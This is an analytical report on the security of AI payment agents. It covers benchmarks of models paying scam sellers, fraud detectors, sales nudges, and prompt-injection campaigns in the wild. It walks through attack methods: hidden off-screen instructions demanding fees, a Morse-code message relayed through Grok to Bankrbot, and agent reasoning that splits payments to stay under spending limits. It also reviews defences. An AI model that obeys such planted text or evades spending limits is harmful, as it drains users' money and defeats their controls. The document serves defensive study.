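Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models a wallet and the same 80 payment tasks, for 960 runs in all. In a typical task, published in November 2026, the agent has to value several companies. It must buy share prices and company filings from competing sellers, often for a tenth of a cent each, stay within a budget and submit an expense report. The researchers simulated the sellers, but the agents made real payments through x402 in USDC, a dollar stablecoin. A scoring program then compared the transfers with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the expense report.

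Some of the sellers tried to cheat the agent. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agent paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. When a seller quoted more than its listed price, the agent accepted in 60 of 343 encounters. These two tricks accounted for 112 of the 141 scams that Chen and colleagues recorded. Nine of the 12 models were scammed at least once.

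The table shows how each model did on the 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers. The other two columns cover all 80 tasks, and the cost includes both the data and the use of the model.

| Model | Adversarial tasks passed (of 26) | Share of traps that worked | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 0.0% | $1.15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 0.0% | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 0.0% | $0.76 |
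| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25 | 0.8% | $1.43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25 | 0.8% | $0.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 2.4% | $1.97 |
| Beam 1.0 | 16 | 13.2% | $0.13 |
| GLM 5.3 | 12 | 11.8% | $0.31 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 | 18.3% | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 31.4% | $0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7 | 8.0% | $0.44 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 28.1% | $0.07 |

A model's cost is a poor guide to how well it resists dishonest sellers. GPT-6.1 Sol cost 26 cents a task and fell for none of the sellers' tricks, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost more and failed 19 of the 26 adversarial tasks. But a failed task doesn't always mean lost money. Sonnet 5.5 made payment or budget errors in only 12 of its 80 tasks, so at least seven of those 19 failures had another cause, such as a wrong answer or an incorrect expense report.

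Three of these models also appear in Gray Swan's injection results. Gemini 4 Argon did well in both tests and Kimi K3.1 Pro did badly in both. Resistance to injection and resistance to dishonest sellers may therefore go together, but three models are too few to establish this.

The largest difference was between two Anthropic models. Sellers asked each of them nine times for a second payment for the same data. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every time, and Sonnet 5.5 paid every time. With only nine encounters each, Opus's true rate of paying twice could be as high as 34 per cent and Sonnet's as low as 66 per cent, but the gap would still be wide.

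In one of these encounters, Opus and Sonnet had each spent $0.012 of a $0.024 budget when a seller asked them to pay again for a filing sheet. Opus refused and bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010. Sonnet paid the first seller another $0.001. Opus passed the task after spending $0.022, and Sonnet failed it after spending $0.013.

The agent that refused the scam therefore spent more than the agent that accepted it. Failing Sonnet still makes sense if the task is meant to test habits, since an agent that pays twice for a filing sheet might also pay twice for a hotel room. But the budgets were all tiny, and a model might check a larger bill more carefully. Each model also ran each task only once, and the simulated sellers shared one receiving wallet. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway the agents used to reach their models and so has a commercial interest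 in agents that pay. BlockRun has published its results and examples for others to check.

An agent can also make a good profit while dishonest suppliers cheat it. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year in which about a quarter of the 576 suppliers were fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol turned 100,000 yuan into about 1.43 million on average, more than any other model, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. An owner who looked only at the year-end balance would not have noticed this weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first at avoiding fraud but only in the middle on profit. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which made one of the other models tested.

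### Twenty kinds of fraud

An operator who cannot trust a model to notice a bad charge might use software to look for one. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, September 2026) tests how well this works. Both researchers work at Gordon AI, which has agent-payment customers and published the detectors being tested. The study divides the evidence of fraud into five levels by who or what can observe it.

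| Level | Evidence in a single request | Evidence that needs a history |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning | The stated plan, and where its information came from | Repeated plans to get around limits |
| Payment request | Amount, payee, retry key | The agent's usual spending and pace |
| Settlement | Whether the payment went through | Failure rates and delays |
| Seller | Whether the price and payee are the expected ones | Price changes, reliability, age |
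| User or organisation | Whether the agent has authority for this purchase | Total spending across all its agents |

No single company observes all five levels. A check on the agent's reasoning cannot detect a payee that changed after the model finished reasoning, so Srivastava and Paul score each detector only on frauds it could in principle observe. Checks that need a history also have difficulty with new customers, who start without one.

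The benchmark contains 20 classes of fraud. Six break a fixed rule, such as a spending limit. Four spread the violation over several payments that each look acceptable. Six involve a genuine seller who takes too much, and four involve a manipulated or misbehaving agent. Srivastava and Paul simulated the traffic using statistics from 1,647 services and 1,068 real payments. They tuned the detectors on honest traffic to flag no more than 10 per cent of sessions (sequences of actions by one agent).

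On fresh traffic, the detectors flagged 6.5 per cent of honest sessions. They flagged eight of the 20 classes of fraud no more often than that, which makes them no better than chance for those classes. Four of the eight involve a genuine seller:

| What the genuine seller does | Sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| Adds a fee for nothing | 0% |
| Charges more than the quoted price | 3% |
| Delivers a cheaper version at full price | 4% |
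| Charges this agent more than other buyers | 6% |
| Adds charges step by step | 43% |
| Gets the agent to retry and pay again | 100% |

Srivastava and Paul included the cheaper version as a control. It can't be detected at any of their five levels, so a high score on it would have suggested a fault in the benchmark. Scores were also at chance for other classes, including payments to a substituted payee, which a list of permitted payees might stop.

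These percentages are rough because each class had only about 30 test sessions. The true rate for overcharging could be as high as 15 per cent. The detectors also relied mainly on the agent's reasoning and the payment request, and made little use of the seller's history, so more data may improve the results.

Many of the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment paid twice when a seller asked, but ordinary software caught every such session (last row of the table). The software relies on an identifier that stays the same for each intended purchase, even if a retry carries a new key. The same check caught 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent paid twice by accident. In the simulated traffic, about 20 per cent of payments fail, agents retry 70 per cent of those, and 65 per cent of the retries result in a double payment. Together, these rates give about nine accidental double payments per 100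 purchases.

### Why overcharging is hard to detect

Overcharging is easy to catch when honest sellers never charge more than their stated price. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, any quote above the listed price counts as a scam, so an agent or a simple program can find every scam by comparing the two. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, honest sellers also sometimes charge more than they quoted. About 14.6 per cent of honest purchases cost more than 1.15 times the quote, 4.8 per cent cost more than 1.45 times, and the highest cost 2.10 times. The dishonest sellers charge between 1.15 and 1.70 times their quote, which is within the range that honest sellers charge.

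The detectors' tolerance settled at 1.45 times the quote, so a seller who quotes $1.00 and charges $1.30 goes undetected. Lowering the tolerance to 1.15 would catch nearly every overcharge, but would also wrongly flag 14.6 per cent of honest purchases. At that tolerance, if one purchase in 100 were an overcharge, 10,000 purchases would produce about 100 correct alarms and 1,445 false ones.

This overlap doesn't fully explain why the detectors flagged only 3 per cent of overcharging sessions. If the dishonest prices were spread evenly between 1.15 and 1.70 times the quote, nearly half would exceed the tolerance. The pipeline combines scores from several detectors, and a high price alone may not have raised the total enough to trigger a flag.

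A seller can also raise prices slowly until the higher price looks normal in the agent's own records. Srivastava and Paul suggest comparing each charge with the seller's publicly advertised price, because the seller can change that price only for all buyers at once. They also expect overcharging to be easier to check in a checkout system such as UCP, where the software can compare the final order with a recorded quote. This expectation is reasonable, but they have no data from such a system.

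### A jailbreak scanner and a plan to evade limits

Security tools that operators already use may miss bad payments. Srivastava and Paul ran the jailbreak detectors from garak, Nvidia's scanner for weaknesses in language models, on the reasoning of misbehaving payment agents. These detectors recognise text meant to make a model abandon its rules. They scored zero on all four classes of fraud that an agent's reasoning can reveal, including plans to evade payment limits.

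The scanner was working properly, since it scored a standard jailbreak phrase 1.0 and a harmless explanation zero. It also gave zero to a sentence in which an agent planned to split a purchase into three payments to stay under its limit. That sentence contains no jailbreak. It describes an ordinary sequence of payments, which is suspicious only to someone who knows that a limit exists and what it is for.

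A language model acting as a judge did the opposite, giving 0.95 to the plan to split the payment and zero to the jailbreak. It caught an average of 26 per cent of cases across the four classes, but also flagged 13.3 per cent of honest reasoning. A set of patterns that Srivastava and Paul wrote for x402 payments caught 20 per cent with no false alarms. The test contained only 51 distinct pieces of reasoning, so small differences between the methods mean little. The scanner's zero is more informative because it has a clear cause. An operator who installs a jailbreak scanner should not expect it to protect a budget.

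### What a human review costs

Many systems send suspicious payments to a person for review. This works for buying a television but not for the payments in Srivastava and Paul's data, whose median was $0.007. They assume that one review costs a dollar, about 143 times the median payment.

False alarms make up much of the cost, because most traffic is honest. With the measured false-alarm rate, the average cost for each honest session is:

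```text
false-alarm rate × cost of one review = 0.065 × $1.00 = $0.065
```

If a session consists of one median payment, the operator spends 6.5 cents on review to protect 0.7 cents. To keep review costs to 1 per cent of the payment, the detectors could raise only one false alarm in about 14,000 sessions. For the $34.50 desk lamp, 6.5 cents is about 0.2 per cent of the price, which a shop or a bank could easily afford.

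In their fuller calculation, Srivastava and Paul also count the fraud that detectors miss. Running the system costs about seven times the value of the payments it protects at a dollar per review, and 1.3 times their value at ten cents per review. The system breaks even when the median payment is around five cents, and when the median payment is 50 cents, the cost falls to 30 per cent of the payments' value.

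The $0.007 figure is based on real payments from only six agents, one of which made 81.6 per cent of them. Other services may see larger payments, but the arithmetic still holds for any system with payments this small. Srivastava and Paul conclude that such a system should have a person review an agent once enough evidence has built up, instead of reviewing individual payments. Until then, the operator has to rely on automatic checks or accept small losses.

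### How listings sway an agent's choice

A seller can also profit by getting the agent to choose a worse or more expensive product before it pays. In the AP2 experiment, a planted instruction moved a product to the top of the ranking. Several other studies found that ordinary sales techniques can influence the agent's choice without a planted instruction.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models a mock shop with eight products in two rows. They shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied their labels, prices and ratings to measure the effect of each change separately. All three models chose products more often in the top row, but the best column differed between models. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5 per cent of the time in the bottom right corner, it chose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the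 top row.

The table shows what happened to a product that each model would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time. The last column comes from a separate test, in which another language model rewrote a product's description without inventing features.

| Model (2025) | With a "Sponsored" label | With an "Overall Pick" label | Average gain from a rewritten description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 2.7 points |
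| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 5.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 4.8 points |

The models slightly penalized sponsored products and strongly favoured those the platform endorsed. A sponsored product can still gain overall if the payment also buys a place in the top row. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) takes these results as a sign that agents may ignore labelled advertisements but amplify messages that look independent. If so, a dishonest seller would do better to disguise an advertisement than to label it. The rewritten descriptions had a less consistent effect, with no statistically significant change in three-quarters of cases and gains of up to 23.6 percentage points in the rest.

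In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a one-sentence sales claim is worth to a seller. They gave a model two products with the same price, ratings and specifications, added a claim to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, a claim that a pair of headphones was a best-seller with over 10,000 customers offset a price increase of 12.9 per cent, or about $17 on a $130 pair. A recommendation from audio experts offset 19.8 per cent, and a note that only a few were left offset 1.6 per cent.

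If the best-seller claim worked equally well for desk lamps, a seller could raise the price of the $34.50 lamp to $38.95, still within the user's $40 limit, and win half the sales against an identical lamp at the old price. The experiment treated every claim as true, but the models had no way to check, and a seller could make the same claim about a lamp that nobody had bought.

The study appeared in October 2026 and covers 113,472 trials, but most of the models it tested are old. The results also varied widely, and for a version of Claude Sonnet the best-seller claim offset a price increase of only 1.8 per cent. Buecheler and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank models, because a model that is not very sensitive to price will accept a large increase even when the claim has little influence.

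Newer models are also easy to sway. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, September 2026) describes an experiment with 3,600 agents in a simulated grocery shop. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the three companies. They chose between two products in each of six categories. The researchers varied which product received the nudge, so an agent that ignored the nudge would choose the nudged product half the time.

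When the shop had preselected one product, agents kept it 92 per cent of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 86 per cent of the time with it. When one product was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction, they chose it 96 per cent of the time without reasoning and 98 per cent with it. Reasoning helped some models far more than others. It lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate of keeping the preselected product from 84 per cent to 48 per cent, about the rate expected by chance.

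Choosing the product labeled as having the most satisfied customers is sensible if the label is true, so that result shows a weakness only where sellers can fake the label. Keeping a preselected product is harder to justify, because preselection is not evidence of quality. However, the user in this experiment stated no preferences, and a more specific request might weaken both effects.

Agents that buy services from other software face similar sales techniques. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested directories in which providers describe their own tools. Agents gave verifiable claims no more weight than empty praise such as "world-class". When a description put praise next to a stated limit on what the tool could do, agents were more likely to pick tools that could not do the job. Sellers may also benefit from responding quickly. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites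 an experiment in which agents favoured the first proposal they received, which made a quick response worth 10 to 30 times as much to a seller as quality.

Telling the agent to be careful has limited value. Allouah and colleagues found that telling models to ignore position barely reduced its effect, although telling them to prioritise price did make them more sensitive to price. A warning about sales language changed the choices of only one of the five models in *Advertising to Agents*. *Advertising to Agents* recommends that directories list capabilities and limits in separate fields, keep sales text away from the agent and randomise the order of the tools. Random order stops any one seller from buying the advantage of being listed first, though the agent still prefers whatever comes first.

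## Attacks and losses recorded outside the laboratory

Fraudsters have begun to build web pages for agents that can pay. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in mid-2026 by the network security vendor Zscaler, describes a website that poses as the documentation for a Python library. Zscaler says the site's owner filled it with phrases that developers search for when a package fails to install, which pushed it to the top of the search results. An agent looking for a fix could therefore find the page on its own.

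According to the page, the error comes from a missing licence key, which costs $3. The same claim appears where human visitors don't see it, in text that the styling code moves off the screen and in the structured data that websites provide to help search engines interpret them. Zscaler suggests that some agents give structured data more weight than ordinary text. The agent can pay through a Stripe checkout link or run code that sends about 0.0012 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to a fixed wallet. After the ether payment, the page displays a fake key, so the purchase appears to have worked. The page also displays a payment request to human visitors.

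Zscaler traced the site to an account on GitHub, where developers publish code. The account had ten code projects, each linked to a similar site. Their names advertise tools for jobs people might give an agent, such as watching for new sneakers, booking restaurant tables and applying for visas. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that the sums of one to five dollars may be deliberate, because they are too small to trigger fraud alerts and fall within most agents' spending limits.

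### Four models paid in a test

To test the page, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and told it to help developers with coding problems. The agent had no spending limit, but it ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no real money. Zscaler tried the agent with 26 models, and four of them paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and Llama 3.3 70B.

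Four of the 26 models, or about 15 per cent, made the payment, but the share of agents in use that would do so would be far lower if most of them run on the other 22 models. Zscaler also does not say how many times it tested each model, so a model that refused might have paid on another try. The lack of a spending limit probably made little difference to a $3 payment, but asking for the user's approval could have made a large difference.

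A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for models to rank the fake address as the official one. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real DeBank site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. The fake site included no request for payment, but a user who trusted the agent's answer could have ended up on a fraudulent page.

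None of this shows that anyone's agent lost money. The wallet on the Python page had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier fraud. Even a payment of exactly the 0.0012 ether requested could have come from a human developer. Payments through the Stripe link would not appear in the wallet, and outsiders can't see them.

Zscaler nevertheless describes its sandbox results as "demonstrating measurable real-world impact", and other accounts go further. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental economic organisation's incident monitor, states that the two campaigns resulted in financial losses. The monitor labels this summary as AI-generated and notes that it does not represent the organisation's official views. The primary report shows only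 an attempt and a test, so anyone who counted incidents from such a list would wrongly record a theft.

### The $5,000 instruction

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, 2026), a post for the security company Forcepoint, describes a planted instruction to pay $5,000. Forcepoint searched live websites for stock phrases addressed to language models. It found the instruction on one site, in a code comment that browsers don't display, along with a PayPal link and the steps for completing the payment. Another site's hidden metadata directed agents to a Stripe donation page.

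Such exact details show that the writer had payment agents in mind. Sewani argues that they also show a weapon ready for use rather than a probe, but a prankster could write the same text in a minute. Other finds on his list look like pranks, including a request for a poem about corn and another to fill a summary with the word "cows". He reports no agent that paid and no test of whether one would. A demand for $5,000 would also be much more likely than one for $3 to exceed a spending cap or surprise a user who had to approve it.

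Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes a page whose code instructs an agent to take its user to a paid "pro plan" and start a login. Unit 42 classes this as a high-severity unauthorised transaction. But the instruction is part of a description of the plan's features, so it could also be aggressive marketing by the seller. Unit 42 grades severity by the writer's apparent intent, because defenders have little information about which attacks succeed.

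| Planted text | Asked for | Did a model obey in a test? | Proven payment by a victim's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Python documentation | $3, or about 0.0012 ether | Yes, 4 of 26 | None |
| Comment with a PayPal link | $5,000 | No test reported | None |
| Metadata with a Stripe link | A donation | No test reported | None |
| "Pro plan" description | A paid subscription | No test reported | None |

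### How common planted instructions are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) gives one of the first large-scale estimates of how common prompt injections are on the web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers sorted the matches into groups and reviewed them partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

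Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts, roughly one host in 87,000. A single site can repeat the same text on thousands of pages, so the rate per page and the rate per host measure different things. Site operators had written about 81 per cent of the injections. Another 18 per cent were in content such as job postings and marketplace listings, and fewer than 2 per cent were in comments and other user contributions. Planting text on someone else's popular page therefore seems to be rare so far, although it would suit a thief well.

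Khodayari and colleagues also used two search services for internet-connected machines, which brought their collection to 15,387 injections. They sorted these by purpose, and one injection could have several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the model, mostly by demanding useless output | 8,894 |
| Stopping the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
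| Replacing the model's task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source, review or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Payment does not appear as a category. A few of the unclear cases could be demands for money, but such demands cannot have been common. The most relevant category for shopping agents is promotion, which includes 1,040 attempts to advertise content or products. These are meant to influence the agent's choice, the stage of a purchase that is hardest to check. Injection rates were also relatively high on shopping sites, even among popular domains, and lower on banking sites.

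Google ran a similar scan of several Common Crawl editions, each with two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used Gemini to classify each match by intent and checked the results by hand. They found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep agents away. The malicious examples were meant to steal data or delete files, and Google describes no attempt to obtain a payment. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but without the underlying counts, the number of additional pages is unknown.

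The counts from both scans are minimums, because the scans can miss the attacks that matter most for payments. They search for known phrases, usually ones that tell a model to disregard its instructions, but the fake Python page presents its fee as a routine step in fixing an error. A skilled thief has good reason to avoid the known phrases. The scans also leave out most social media and pages behind a login, and they can miss planted text that a site shows only to agents.

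### Four cases in which money moved

Lists of losses caused by AI agents often include Freysa, AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde. In each case, cryptocurrency left an agent's wallet, but the causes have little in common.

In Freysa, a public game in November 2024, the operators gave an agent control of a prize fund and instructed it never to release the money. Players paid a fee for each message, and most of each fee went into the fund. After 481 failed attempts, one player won about 13.2 ether, then worth roughly $47,000, by telling the model that its function for releasing money was meant for receiving it. This direct injection moved real money, which is good evidence that the technique worked on that model. The operators had invited people to try and the players had funded the prize, so it was not a theft.

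AIXBT, an agent that posted about cryptocurrency on X, lost 55.5 ether in March 2025, worth roughly $106,000 at the time. Its maintainer said that an intruder had gained access to the agent's control dashboard and queued prompts telling it to send the money. Because the prompts arrived through a channel reserved for the operator, the agent correctly treated them as the operator's orders. Preventing the theft would have required better security on the dashboard, rather than better resistance to prompt injection.

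Lobstar Wilde's owner, who writes as pashpashpash, gives a detailed account of the case in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. In February 2026 he gave the agent a wallet with $50,000 and an account on X. Strangers created a token in its name and sent the agent 5 per cent of the supply. The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and giving it to people who begged for money.

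Then the agent's session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded the 200-character limit. The owner started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent resumed its habit of giving tokens away after reading them, but did not learn that it already owned a large number of tokens. When someone asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook its whole balance of 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent everything.

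The owner first suspected an injection and then ruled it out. The story about the uncle may well have been false, but the person telling it asked for $320, and the agent would probably have sent about that much if it had known its balance. The begging prompted the payment, which was so large because of the agent's own error. A simple program that compared the amount sent with the amount just bought would have caught the error.

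The size of this loss is uncertain too. The owner valued the tokens at about $450,000, while the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog valued them at about $250,000. Both figures are probably higher than what the agent could have sold them for, since selling 5 per cent of a new token's supply at once would push its price down. The agent had received the tokens as a gift, and the publicity brought in trading fees. By the end of that day the wallet held over $300,000, six times the owner's original stake.

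The clearest theft by injection came on 4 May 2026 and involved two systems. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on X in public. Bankrbot is an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions when someone tags it in a post, and its operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it, including Grok's. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from public posts and the blockchain record:

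1. A membership token in Grok's wallet reportedly expanded what the wallet was allowed to do. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker had sent it there.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it.
3. Grok's public reply contained the translation, an instruction to Bankrbot to send tokens to the attacker.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion tokens.

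Estimates of the amount taken from the Grok wallet range from about $150,000, in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, to $200,000. Bankr's developer said that 80 per cent of the funds had come back, which would leave between $30,000 and $40,000 in dispute. The attacker's original post has disappeared, so its exact wording is unconfirmed, but the transfer is recorded on the blockchain.

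Grok produced only text, but the text moved money because Bankrbot read it and had permission to pay. Bankrbot was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, since it used Grok's wallet for someone who had no right to it. According to the developer, an earlier version of Bankrbot had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but Bankr lost the rule when it rewrote the agent. Bankr has since added a stronger block.

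| Case | Date | What left the wallet | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa | November 2024 | 13.2 ether, roughly $47,000 | Sanctioned contest, won by injection |
| AIXBT | March 2025 | 55.5 ether, roughly $106,000 | Stolen access |
| Lobstar Wilde | February 2026 | 52 million tokens, valued at $250,000 to $450,000 | Agent error |
| Grok and Bankrbot | May 2026 | 3 billion tokens, valued at $150,000 to $200,000 | Injection |

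Together, the four cases could be reported as $550,000 to $800,000 in losses from attacks on AI agents. Only about a quarter of that was taken by injection without the owner's consent, and most of that quarter was returned.

### Losses that nobody would see

All four cases involve cryptocurrency, and three of the agents had a public account on X. This pattern reflects which losses outsiders can see as much as where losses happen. Anyone can look up a transfer on a public blockchain, and a famous agent that gives away a large sum attracts attention within minutes. Only the shopper, the shop and the payment companies would see a wrong card payment by an ordinary shopper's agent.

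Shoppers may not notice a $3 charge, or may not think it worth a complaint. Those who complain may not know that their agent read a planted instruction, and the bank may record only a disputed purchase. Card fraud data may not show whether a person or an agent made the payment, particularly when the agent used a browser and a saved card. Tokens issued specifically for agents could make these payments easier to identify, but someone would still have to find out why the agent made them. A business whose agent pays a false invoice also has an obvious reason not to disclose the loss.

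Security vendors fill part of this gap, but they choose what to publish, so striking examples are more likely to appear than dull ones. Zscaler, Forcepoint and Unit 42 all promote their companies' products alongside their findings, though other people can check those findings by inspecting the pages they name. Sewani gives ten examples but not the number of pages searched, so we can't tell from them how common such text is.

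### Why the laboratory rates are so much higher

In experiments, planted instructions have often succeeded in a large share of attempts, and even against some models from late 2026 they usually succeeded within 15 tries. Outside the laboratory, one theft by prompt injection is well documented. Several things could explain the difference.

An experiment begins with an agent that has the right tools and is already reading the attacker's text. On the web, the agent first has to find the page, and most programs that read it can't pay for anything. The number of successful thefts is roughly:

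```text
visits by AI systems × share that can pay × share that obey × share of payments that go through
```

Suppose that AI systems visit the fake Python page 10,000 times, that 1 per cent of them can pay, and that caps and requests for approval stop half of the attempted payments. These figures are invented. If the systems obeyed the page at the rate found in Zscaler's test, 4 in 26, it would receive about eight payments, or $23. If half of the visitors could pay, the same attack would bring in about 385 payments, or $1,150.

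Real attacks have also been much cruder than those in experiments. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had found on 13 models that were asked to summarise the page. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. Small models that received the page as plain text followed it most often, in 8 per cent of runs, while closed commercial models did so in 0.6 per cent. The test involved no payments and the injections had many aims, but it shows how weak the average planted instruction is. Google likewise saw little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

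Google says this is because injection was difficult and unreliable, so criminals had better uses for their time. The people behind the fake Python page also charged humans, in case injection failed. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable and criminals use AI to automate their own work. The methods are already public, so attackers' low skill offers only temporary protection.

The available evidence can't rule out unreported losses as another explanation. Scattered $3 payments could easily go unreported. A large campaign through card payments is less likely to stay hidden, since thousands of complaints about the same merchant would probably lead a payment company to investigate. Stablecoin payments to constantly changing wallets would be harder to connect.

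The best-supported explanations for the low number of recorded thefts are that few agents could pay and that the attacks were poor. Both could be true even if agents are easy to fool. Google's scan ended in February 2026 and Zscaler's report appeared that summer, but ChatGPT Wallet and payments in Gemini Tasks arrived only in November. The count therefore comes mostly from a period when attackers would have found few agents with money to spend.

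## Tests of defences for payment agents

Agents that can spend money are now much easier to find, so their users depend more on defences that protect that money. Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, filter the instructions out before the model reads them, or keep outside text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. They can also check each payment against fixed rules, or ask the user to approve it and cap what the agent may spend. Researchers have tested all of these defences, though mostly in simulations.

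### Training and filters

Developers train a model against injection by showing it many planted instructions and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. A filter is a separate, usually much smaller model that reads a tool's output before the agent does and blocks or removes anything that looks like an attack. An option that takes fewer resources is to change only the prompt, either by marking where outside text begins and ends, which researchers call spotlighting, or by repeating the user's request after that text.

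These measures can look almost perfect when tested against a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with attackers who adapted to each one. Some of the defences were designed to stop other kinds of misuse. Their programs wrote an attack, tried it on the defended model and used the result to write a better one. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences by hand.

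AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and repeating the request, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. Three of the four filters let through more than 90 per cent of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71 per cent. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which rely on similar defences and have little reason to exaggerate the failures.

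These attackers had plenty of computing power and could see each filter's confidence scores, which few criminals could do. *AutoDojo* tested a more limited attacker, a language model that had six rounds to improve each attack and learned only how often earlier versions had worked. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, this still raised the success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28.0 per cent. With no defence the rate was 52.4 per cent, so the filter stopped about half of the attacks that would have worked. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6 per cent, so a filter's score depends heavily on the model the agent uses.

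Filters also remove harmless text that the agent needs. A shopping agent, for example, might lose the reviews it was supposed to compare. In the same tests, PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

The wording of a user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* sorted user tasks by how much they leave to outside text. Some requests give every detail, such as a new address to save. Others name the action but leave the details open, such as paying a bill whose payee and amount are in a file. The loosest leave the action itself open, such as telling the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list. Adaptive attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent with PIGuard succeeded 17.3 per cent of the time when the request gave every detail and 54.2 per cent of the time when it left the action open. With an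 open request, the attacker can write ordinary-looking data and does not need a command that a filter might recognise. A request for a desk lamp with good reviews falls between these two, because it leaves the payee, the amount and the item to the sellers' text.

Training has improved since these tests. MetaSecAlign's developers trained it on attacks they had prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that in earlier work on image recognition, training made models truly robust only when it included new attacks generated as the model learned. OpenAI seems to come closer to this by training its models against GPT-Red, and injection scores have fallen sharply in the newest models, though not to zero. Filters remain useful against unsophisticated attackers, who seem to have written most of the planted instructions found on the web so far.

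### CaMeL and isolation

Developers who use isolation assume that outside text will sometimes fool a model, so they limit what the fooled model can do. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a more complete version that Debenedetti and others published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes its main parts. For the desk lamp, they would work roughly like this:

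1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no listings or reviews. It writes a short program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the search results in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. To pick a lamp, the program calls a quarantined model, which reads the listings but has no tools. The interpreter stores its answer in another variable.
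4. The interpreter tags every value with its origin. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their tags against security policies, which are small programs written in advance.

An invented and simplified program for this purchase might be:

```python
lamps = search_shop("desk lamp", max_price=40)
choice = quarantined_model("Pick the lamp with the best reviews", lamps)
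submit_payment(payee=choice.seller, amount=choice.price,
               item=choice.name, delivery_address=profile.address)
```

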